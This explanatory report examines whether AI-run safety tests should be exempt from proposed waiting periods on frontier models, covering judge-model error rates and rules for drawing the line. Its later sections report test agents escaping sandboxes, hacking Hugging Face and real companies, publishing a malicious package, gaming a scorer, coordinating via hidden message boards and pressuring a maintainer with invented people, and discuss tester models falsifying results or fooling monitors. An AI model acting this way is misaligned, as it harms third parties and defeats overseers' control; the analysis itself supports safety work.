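# AI systems as safety testers: whether their tests should be exempt from limits on AI development, and how far the results can be trusted

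## The waiting period, the exemption for safety work, and the kinds of automated test

AI developers test new models for dangerous behaviour, and they increasingly use other AI models to write the trick questions, mark the answers and look for faults that nobody listed in advance. Sometimes the testing model is a copy of the model under test. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a law to stop developers from using a newly trained frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) to improve its successors until a fixed time has passed. Anthropic is trying a short version of the rule on itself, which allows safety work to continue during the wait. Somebody therefore has to decide whether using one model to test another counts as safety work.

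*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially (passage reproduced in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

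The trial at Anthropic is voluntary and much shorter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes the company's commitment to keep any model that advances the frontier out of capability research, meaning work intended to make future models more capable, for 14 days after its training ends. The end of training can be well before the model's public release. The commitment does not cover models that don't advance the frontier. It also applies only to the new model, so Anthropic's researchers can still do capability research with older models during those two weeks.

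Safety and security work is exempt from the bar, but only once Anthropic has confirmed internally that the new model is safe to use. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) both report this condition. Before that confirmation, Anthropic should not use the model even for safety research. From then until the 14 days end, it can use the model for safety research but not for capability research. After the 14 days, the trial no longer restricts the model's use.

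Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. A model with those skills can do damage when it runs a test as well as when it undergoes one, which is a practical reason to require clearance. But if only a cleared model may do safety research, people or older models have to run the tests that clear a new one, unless the company lets the new model contribute to its own clearance.

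Anthropic also moved the start of pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Most of the headlines that day were about this delay. Only the waiting period needs an exemption, because it restricts some uses of a finished model, while the delay affects a model that does not exist yet.

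Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety work, although people dispute where safety work ends. This is the main objection to the trial in TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter piece by a critic who runs coding agents daily. The piece says Amodei accepts that an evaluator could judge where the line falls, but commits nobody to checking the 14 days, logging which jobs used the new model or publishing the log. The objection is fair, although Anthropic now has embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, who could check. Radar Digital adds that the company intends to publish updates on the results of its voluntary measures, but a company's updates about itself are weaker evidence than a log that an outsider can read.

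### Recursive self-improvement and what a wait buys

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build better AI models, which then do the same. A model that writes training code or runs experiments shortens the work on its successor, and the more capable successor may shorten the next round further. In a passage that Häggström and Lifland both quote, Amodei says this happens in degrees. The mild forms are jobs that companies have given to models for years, such as making the mathematics on their chips more efficient and writing code that filters data. In the most extreme form, which he calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, and that successor the next one, with no human intervening or understanding. He thinks that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

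Developers have already partly automated AI research. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to TechTrenches' summary, METR found that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about four-fifths of the gain. The range is wide, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the finding is better evidence that progress sped up than of how much it did. IFP, a think tank in Washington, describes an earlier letter, from July 2026, in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. They claimed that the companies were close to automating that research fully.

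A waiting period interrupts the loop between the end of a model's training and its first use in improving later models. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates the resulting delay using a model of AI development. A wait of 60 to 90 days would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. For the longer wait, the estimate assumes a start in January 2027 and a fresh wait for every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous, and the uncertainty around both medians is large. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the company to stop altogether, calculates that six more generations of Claude at 14 days each would add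 up to 84 days, which he finds absurdly little. According to The Straits Times, Amodei defends the period by saying that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting at once on the next generation, and that the period may grow.

These estimates concern how long dangerous capabilities take to arrive. The wait also gives human researchers time to examine the new model, according to Mynavi News. Two weeks is short for that. A person who needs five minutes to read one transcript of a model's behaviour can read 960 in ten eight-hour days, and a serious test can produce many times that number. Developers will want AI models to do much of the reading, and the newest model will often be the most capable reader they have. If the exemption excludes that model, testers lose time the wait was supposed to give them, but if it admits the model too easily, the developer can continue capability research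 by calling it safety work.

### Four kinds of automated test

In the simplest kind of automated test, one model grades the outputs of another. The grader, called a judge model, receives a written rule and an answer, and returns a verdict or a score. For example, a judge model might read 10,000 answers to medical questions and mark each one that recommends an unsafe dose.

In automated red-teaming, one model attacks another. The attacker model tries to elicit a forbidden behaviour from the target model, which is the model under test. It sends a prompt, reads the reply and tries again, and a judge model often decides whether an attempt has worked. If the target refuses to write password-stealing software, for example, the attacker might present the request as a school exercise, then as a scene in a play, until the target writes the program. If a test reports few or no successful attacks, the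 target may be robust, the attacker may be weak, or the judge may have missed successful attempts.

In an automated audit, an AI model gets access to the target model, some tools and an open instruction to find out what is wrong. It has no complete list of forbidden behaviours, so it chooses what to investigate. An audit can therefore find a fault that nobody had thought to test for. For example, an auditor might set the target a series of long programming jobs and find that the target reports software checks as passed when it never ran them. An audit that finds no faults is harder to interpret, because nobody knows what share of the possible faults the auditor looked for.

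Any of these tests can be a self-evaluation, in which a model grades, attacks or audits itself or a model from the same family. For example, a new model might grade transcripts of another copy of itself dealing with simulated customers. Self-evaluation needs its own name because a tester that resembles its target may share the target's blind spots.

Whether a test needs the exemption during a waiting period depends largely on the new model's role. When an older model attacks the new one, the new model is only the target. Nobody is using it to do research, so the ban in Anthropic's trial barely affects the test. When the new model does the attacking, grading or auditing, the developer is using it for research and needs the exemption. A new model that tests a copy of itself is both tester and target, so the test still needs the exemption.

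### Three rates, on one example

Suppose that an attacker model sends a target 200 prompts, one try each, to get it to write usable phishing emails, and that a judge model reports 30 successes. Human experts then read all 200 replies and find that 40 of them contain a usable phishing email. The counts (invented for the purpose) come out like this:

| | Judge reported a fault | Judge reported no fault | Total |
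|---|---|---|---|
| Usable phishing email | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Harmless reply | 6 | 154 | 160 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour, as decided by a stated judge over a stated number of tries. Here it is 30 out of 200, or 15 per cent. The definition includes the judge because the human experts would put the rate at 20 per cent from the same replies. It includes the number of tries because the same target will usually have a much higher rate if the attacker gets ten tries at each prompt and the prompt counts as a success when any of them works.

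The miss rate is the share of real faults that the judge failed to report, which was 16 out of 40, or 40 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the judge reported as faults, which was 6 out of 160, or 3.75 per cent. This is different from the share of the judge's reports that were wrong, which was 6 out of 30, or 20 per cent.

The rates fit together in a short formula. Write *p* for the true share of successful attacks, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. The attack success rate that the judge reports is then

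*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

which in the example is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.0375 = 0.15. The judge's figure is too low because its misses outnumber its false alarms. Had it raised 16 false alarms instead of 6, it would have reported exactly 40 successes, the correct total, with 32 of its 200 verdicts wrong. An attack success rate can therefore look right while the judge behind it is poor, and only a check of individual verdicts will reveal the problem.

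The whole test also has a miss rate, which can be higher than the judge's because the judge evaluates only the responses that the attacks produced. If the target would also write ransomware but no prompt asked for it, the test misses that fault, however good the judge is.

### Permission and reliance

Anyone ruling on an automated test during a waiting period must decide whether the developer may run it and whether anyone may rely on the result as a safety check. The first decision depends on what the test is for, where its outputs go and whether the developer has cleared the model that runs it. The second depends on the rates above and on how well human testers would have done the same job.

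Whether a test should be exempt is a separate question from whether its results can be trusted. The phishing test is safety work on any ordinary reading, and an exemption ought to cover it if it uses a cleared model. But a pass from a judge that misses 40 per cent of real faults is not a good reason to call the target safe. Another judge model might rarely err, but if its developer used its scores to train a more capable successor, producing them could still be capability research.

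How far the test results can be trusted would matter more under the law that Amodei wants than it does now. Mynavi News reports that he would require testing by a government agency or a government-licensed third party, and would let the authorities block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. If those testers use AI models to run the tests, a high miss rate could let a dangerous model through with official approval, and a high false alarm rate could hold back a harmless one.

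## Deciding which automated tests count as safety work

Most proposals to slow AI development allow safety work, but they differ on whether AI models should do it and how to exclude capability research. Under IFP's pacing proposal, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. Developers that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift computing power and staff to spreading existing AI more widely, or to research that makes further automation safer. IFP leaves open which activities pacing should cover.

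The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies wait nine months after a model's training ends before using it for AI research and development. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²², and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task). Existing models could stay in use, so a developer could still use one to grade answers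 without breaching the limits on training. But the researchers reject the hope that AI models could do most alignment research (getting models to pursue the goals people intend) during a short pause, calling it "an irresponsible gamble".

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes four safeguards, none of which is a waiting period. It says that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. Under this rule, a developer could run an automated test but would be limited in what it could conclude from the result.

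### The case for an exemption

A developer would learn little about its model during a waiting period that stopped testing as well as capability research. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says that this autumn's delay to pre-training freed staff for security work, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 of its own security issues. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show how serious the issues were, but they were found because people spent the delay looking for them.

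Time is short even with an exemption. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter writer miclchen, quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three weeks actively evaluating it. A 14-day wait contains ten working days. Tests can continue afterwards, but by then the developer may already be using the new model to build its successor. AI testers can fit more testing into those two weeks because they can run day and night, in as many copies as the developer has chips for.

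The newest model may also find faults that an older one would miss. Capabilities sometimes improve suddenly, and IFP gives the example of Claude Mythos, which brought a marked gain in cybersecurity skill. After such a jump, an attacker model from the previous generation may be unable to set tasks that reveal what the new model can do, or to understand its answers. For example, if the new model hides a flaw in a long program, a weaker grader may miss it. This is plausible, but a model that is better at hacking isn't necessarily better at grading. A developer should try both the older and newer testers on faults it already knows about before claiming that barring the newer one would make its testing worse.

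People with the right skills are scarce too. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the kind of research they want to restrict. They see this as an advantage because inspectors would have fewer researchers to watch, but it is a problem for testing, since the people who can audit a frontier model come largely from the same small group. The shortage matters less for simple work, such as marking answers to medical questions, which a developer can pay nurses to do. Scarcity is therefore a better argument for exempting difficult attacks and open-ended audits than routine grading.

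### Four objections and their replies

A test can become capability research when its outputs are used to train a model. Suppose a new model grades 10,000 programming answers for hidden bugs. The developer can discard the buggy ones and train its next model on the rest, or use the grader's marks as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Attacks from tests can also be used for training, as those from the attacker model GPT-Red are.

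The AI Futures Project worries about a similar loophole involving customers. A company with a limit on its internal computing could let an outside firm generate data with its model, then take the data back, already filtered and graded. The group's best guess at a remedy is for companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on records of customers' use. Developers could likewise agree not to train on test outputs. But a complete ban would rule out the obvious way to repair a model that falls for an attack, which is to train it on that attack. A narrower ban would let developers use the attacks to repair the tested model but not to train its successors.

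Test suites raise a related problem, because they can also be used as training environments. To find out whether a model cheats on long programming jobs, testers might build a simulated office with files, software tools, a list of tasks and a program that scores the work. Reinforcement learning needs the same parts, so the developer could train its next model there without changing anything.

Locking the environment away until the wait ends does not fully solve this. Suppose the new model spends the first three days of a 14-day wait building it. The developer can start training in it on day 15. Without the exemption, the model could not have started building until day 15 and would have finished on day 17, so the developer has gained three days. Holding each output for 14 days from its completion would remove this head start, because an environment finished on day 3 would become available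 at the end of day 17. But no hold can delay what researchers learn from watching the new model work.

Developers can also relabel capability research as safety work, often without lying. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two and companies to know far more than a regulator about the proportions. Research that makes a model follow long instructions faithfully may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model better at engineering.

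The group's reply is to make companies publish the code and results of everything they run on their safety computing, apart from exceptions approved by auditors. A company that did capability research there would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might then keep the company's newest code out of their experiments for fear of exposing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models that matter. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a small safety share, about 5 per cent of a company's computing, and raise it to perhaps 25 per cent once the arrangement produced safety progress without much capability progress. Publishing the results of automated red-teaming raises a further problem, because criminals could use any attack that still works. The public record would have to leave out such attacks, at least until the developer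 had fixed the fault.

The fourth objection is that the tester is itself a new model that nobody understands well. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents with goals of their own might falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report harmful behaviour by other models. Agents might also use computing power meant for experiments to look for ways around their monitors. According to the AI Futures Project, one advantage of the nine-month rule is that a model able to sabotage AI research would get the chance to do so later.

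Developers can partly answer this objection by treating reported faults differently from clean results. A person can check a fault the new model reports by rerunning the attack, but if the model reports none, no single rerun can show whether it missed or concealed one. So a cleared new model could search for faults while people, or older models with a known record, decided whether the target passed. The developer would still have to monitor the new model separately for misuse of its computing power.

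### What a leak would cost

Lifland estimates roughly how far a wait would delay two milestones if the rule held. An exemption would reduce that delay if the exempt safety work also advanced capabilities, but nobody has measured well how far it does. In a related calculation, the AI Futures Project assumes that a company gives 25 per cent of its computing to safety research, and that this advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent on capability research would. The effect on capabilities would then be the same as if a fifth of the safety computing had gone to capability research.

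Suppose a developer reclassified all the work barred during the wait as exempt, and a fifth of that work's value leaked, shortening the delay by a fifth. The losses would be as follows.

| Waiting period | Milestone | Delay if the rule holds | Loss from a one-fifth leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | about 3 days |
| 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | about 6 days |
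| 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | about 12 days |
| 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | about 3 to 4 weeks |

The figures in the last column are reliable only if the assumption of proportion holds, and one good idea can contribute more than a month of routine experiments. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. A one-fifth leak in the 14-day rule would cancel about as much delay as the company gained from those six weeks.

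### Four ways to draw the line

A regulator could exempt whatever work a developer declares to be for safety. Anthropic applies this purpose rule to itself in its trial. The rule is easy to apply and covers kinds of test that nobody has thought of yet, but intentions are hard to inspect. Scher and colleagues would check on restricted research through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering, which suit a treaty between governments better than the daily running of a test team. TechTrenches compares the 14-day embargo to the written rules its author gives to coding agents. One agent ignored a rule in capital letters and uploaded code twice. The author concludes that a limit binds only when software enforces it, and a declaration of purpose is very hard to turn into software.

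Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The second exemption doesn't distinguish safety tests from capability experiments, and it doesn't need to, because the Act mostly regulates products. But a waiting period restricts what a developer does internally before release, so a law that copied this exemption would allow the research that the waiting period is meant to stop.

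In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a different kind of exemption, which would have let people break digital locks to test AI models for bias and other faults. One reason was that common techniques, such as writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards, did not generally seem to break such locks. Outside researchers therefore gained no new legal protection. The proposed exemption would have covered only liability for breaking digital locks, and would not have affected what a developer may do with its own new model during a waiting period.

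An output rule would exempt a test if its outputs are not used to build more capable models. The developer would record where every batch of attacks, scores and transcripts went, and store them where the teams that train new models couldn't access them. Software can enforce the access restrictions, and an auditor can check the access records. The rule has trouble with delayed reuse, because a test exempted in March could become capability research in May if its outputs are then used to build a more capable model. It also can't stop a tester from telling a colleague what the new model does well.

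Under a model rule, the exemption would depend on which model does the testing. Without carve-outs, the nine-month proposal is a rule of this kind, because it lets older models do any AI research, including safety tests, and newer models do none. Auditors would still have to decide whether an activity counted as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do, but they would not have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

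The drawback of using an older tester depends on how much older it is than the target. According to TechTrenches, Claude Opus 5.5 was released on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, seven weeks later. During a 14-day wait, the next-best tester might therefore be only a couple of months older than the target, but a nine-month rule would leave a much wider gap.

A budget rule would ignore purpose and set one limit on computing power for all internal work. The AI Futures Project mentions a version in which companies spend at least 90 per cent of their computing power on serving customers, which leaves at most 10 per cent for everything else. A developer would gain nothing by relabelling capability research as safety testing, because both draw on the same 10 per cent. But safety testing would then compete with capability research for computing power, and a company in a race has strong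 reasons to favour capabilities. The AI Futures Project's main proposal therefore reserves a share for each: 70 per cent for customers, 25 per cent for published safety research and 5 per cent for whatever the company likes. Reserving a share for safety research again requires a definition of it, although publication does much to prevent mislabelling. Computing power is also a poor measure of effort when a job that needs little of it produces a valuable result, as the three-day environment did.

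### Six jobs under the four rules

The table below shows the differences on particular jobs. In each job, a company's safety team uses a new, cleared model during a waiting period. The output rule here is the version that allows repairs to the tested model but bars the use of test outputs to train its successors.

| Job | Purpose rule | Output rule | Model rule | Budget rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
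| Grading answers for a safety report | Exempt | Exempt | Barred | Allowed, at low cost |
| Attacking a classifier, a filter that blocks dangerous requests | Exempt | Exempt | Barred | Allowed, at moderate cost |
| Training the next model on the attacks found | Exempt if the aim is to make it refuse them | Barred | Barred | Allowed, at high cost |
| Building a test environment that later serves for training | Building exempt, reuse not | Barred unless it stays out of training | Barred | Allowed, at low cost |
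| Auditing a successor during its training | Exempt | Depends on who gets the findings | Barred | Allowed, at moderate cost |
| Automated alignment research | Exempt | Depends on whether successors use the results | Barred | Allowed, at high cost |

The purpose rule exempts nearly all six jobs in the table, while the model rule bars all of them. If an older model did the same jobs, the model rule would allow them all, even training the next model on the attacks. The budget rule allows any job until the computing budget runs out, and would allow plain capability research within the same limit. Only the output rule distinguishes between the jobs, because it depends on what each one contributes to the next model.

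Under this rule, if the new model finds 500 prompts that get past the classifier, the developer may use them to repair the classifier but not to train the next model, even to make that model safer. In practice, this restriction would do little harm if it delayed reuse for a fixed time instead of banning it permanently. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, and the 500 prompts would be available by then.

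The test environment is harder to police. Everyone involved may sincerely regard it as a safety test when the new model finishes it. The purpose rule treats its reuse for training as a separate job, which nothing bars after the 14 days. The budget rule records a small expense but not the benefit. A hold on the environment would cover the reuse, provided the developer had listed the environment as an output when the model built it.

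An audit of a successor produces safety findings, such as "the model lies about failed checks", and findings that show the training team where to improve the model, such as "the model gives up on long proofs". Both often appear in one report. The developer could send the safety findings to the people who decide whether training continues and hold back the rest, but whoever sorts them needs to be independent of the training team. Auditing a successor is also the job where sabotage would do the most damage, because the auditor could approve a model that shares its own hidden faults. Of the four rules, only the model rule offers some protection against this, because it requires an auditor that people have had longer to study.

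Automated alignment research is the hardest of the six to classify. IFP describes an Anthropic project in which the company's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. A comparison with two people on one problem is weak evidence that models are better alignment researchers in general, but it suggests that a new model could complete a serious research project, perhaps two in a row, within a 14-day wait.

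The project studies safety, but IFP cites its result as a sign that models are gaining research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. A company needs that ability to automate any kind of AI research. The software that lets models propose and test safety hypotheses could probably run capability experiments after small changes, so an output rule would have to cover the software and the records of failed experiments as well as the finished method. Scher and colleagues worry that early models may be too weak to solve the difficult alignment problems, and that models strong enough to solve them may be too dangerous to build. That is a reason not to make a short pause depend on the results, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to allow the experiments.

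An output rule with a hold is enough for jobs whose outputs are easy to list, such as grading answers and attacking a classifier. The benefits of auditing successors and of automated alignment research spread too widely to trace fully, so a regulator would do better to also limit the size of this work with a budget. The AI Futures Project suggests something similar as an addition to its nine-month rule. Safety research would get a reserved share of computing power, and the company would publish the results and do no safety research outside that share. A developer would then have a reason to save the share for its hardest tests and give routine grading to an older model.

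## Keeping a test from causing harm

The hardest tests are often the most dangerous to run. In the summer of 2026, models in cybersecurity tests attacked real companies and people. The testers had usually switched off some of the models' safeguards to find out what the models could do without them.

Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a computer set up for the purpose and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Developers use the results to judge how much a model could help a criminal and which safeguards it needs before release.

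### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The largest case began in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI put each of its agents (models that work alone through many steps) in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to be isolated from the other agents and the internet. But the sandboxes could reach a shared server for installing software, and that server could reach the internet.

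OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the server and used the server to get onto the internet and leave messages for each other. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents involved between 7 and 13 July at about 1,200. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

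Agents stuck on their tasks looked for answers on outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI blames both the models and the test. In the test, 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had rewarded some of them for cheating. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these evaluations.

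OpenAI had early warnings. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem on the server in early July didn't know how significant these findings were. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new board.

The agents' behaviour also spoiled the test. Greenblatt reports that they found a way to cheat on all of ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. According to OpenAI, its scorer didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so the later attacks didn't raise the agents' scores. A score gained by cheating is poor evidence of the skill being tested, so the same lapse can make a test both harmful and unreliable.

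### Tests built by Irregular

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. All six used environments from Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

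In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

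Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. When its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Closing the connection would have prevented the harm without correcting either fault.

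Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the exercise with the clashing name, a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data. Irregular's initial review had missed that the fictional name matched a little-known real domain. The firm says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It did not give a total, as The Record points out, so outsiders cannot work out how many attacks that rate represents.

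Other developers' models attacked real systems in Irregular's tests too. An OpenAI model broke into a real website after the same kind of name clash, according to OpenAI's post about outside testing (2026). Irregular found no effect beyond that site's own data. ComplexDiscovery reports that Meta confirmed a similar case, in which its model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness at an unnamed company. Meta has not confirmed a further claim that the model altered that company's internal systems. Johnson also lists Google among the companies whose models escaped from tests that summer. When several developers rely on one testing firm, one mistake in its set-up can affect all of them.

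### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave models internet access while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. It wanted the models to have what a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The worst of these came from an agent that tried to get malicious code accepted by an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

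Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. Anthropic's first search found six runs in 141,006. The comparison is rough, because AISI's runs shared one hard challenge and a single agent's sustained activity accounted for most of the actions. But it suggests that the rate depends heavily on the set-up, and that a low rate across all of a developer's tests gives little reassurance about any particular test.

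According to AISI, the attacks happened partly because nobody was monitoring the runs live and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, although AISI saw the same behaviour in runs with correct instructions. The programmer Simon Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given an open connection and disabled filters. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

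### Which tests stopped, and for how long

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reading the transcripts. It restarted the internal ones after a short break and the external ones after "several weeks", as Reuters reported on 31 August. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and had resumed most of that training by the end of August.

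OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July and later quarantined the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August it said that some research was slowly resuming under new controls and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In the meantime it used smaller training runs and evaluations to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards. In September OpenAI paused training again, and this time it paused evaluation too.

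The argument for exempting tests is that a new model needs to be examined during the wait, but both companies had to stop some of their tests. Anthropic's external cyber tests were suspended for longer than its 14-day waiting period. If that happened during a wait, the developer could start capability research with a model that outsiders had not finished testing. A regulator could pause the waiting period while required tests are suspended. The developer would then have an incentive to restart the tests too early, so somebody else should approve the restart.

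### Five conditions for running a test

A waiting period would not have prevented any of these attacks, because it does not restrict tests of the new model. The conditions below should therefore apply to any test that gives tools to a capable model, whether or not the test needs the exemption.

These conditions largely follow the practices that Anthropic now asks of outside testers in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI has announced a review of its own outside testing that covers most of the same points. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each condition could have prevented the harm.

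| Condition | Hugging Face | Irregular's tests | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation checked before the run | Only if the check had exposed unknown flaws | Yes | No, because the access was deliberate |
| Written scope | Doubtful | In some runs | Possibly |
| Live monitoring | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Stop rule | Probably, if OpenAI had applied it before July | In some runs, if the model could end its task | Only after an alert |
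| Incident reporting | Probably, if the May warning had reached the right people | The later incidents, possibly | No |

**Isolation.** Anthropic's default is a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Trying to load a web page from inside the sandbox would probably have revealed Irregular's open connection. OpenAI's case is harder, because the company had tested its sandbox but didn't know about the flaws the agents found. Anthropic therefore also wants the tested model to try to escape before the real test, with no internet access and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

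If this drill ran during a waiting period, a new model would be doing security work, possibly before the developer had cleared it. A rule could allow the drill as part of the test if the results went only to the people who maintain the sandbox.

A test's prompt should list the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the sandbox, whereas the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents set such limits. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised to the Opus 4.7 transcripts, the model went ahead significantly less often.

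Other models paid less attention to limits. AISI's prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, though it didn't explain how agents could use the internet. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against its goal. A written scope helps most when a model has misunderstood its task. It also gives a monitor something to check the model's actions against.

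Testers should check that the task can be solved within the scope, because agents given impossible tasks caused much of the trouble at OpenAI and some of it at AISI.

**Live monitoring.** OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. AISI's agents were acting outside their limits from 25 July, but its general security monitoring raised no alert until 28 July. Anthropic reports its new live monitors, which block an action before it runs, reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. Both companies' claims are about known attacks, which they studied before improving their monitors, so the monitors may do worse against new ones.

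A monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning can also be misled. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Monitors should also check the model's actions and network traffic.

Monitors can also raise false alarms, because a model in a hacking test behaves suspiciously even when it follows the rules. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless runs, it would have raised about 1,410 false alarms across the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched. Claude broke into real systems in only six of those runs. People could not investigate every alarm as it happened, but the tester could automatically end each flagged run and lose only about 1 per cent of the data. The lost runs would probably include some of the most inventive ones, so the tester should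 report how many it ended.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its alert. A stop rule should also specify who can restart a test and what they must know first, because OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July without understanding what the agents had been doing.

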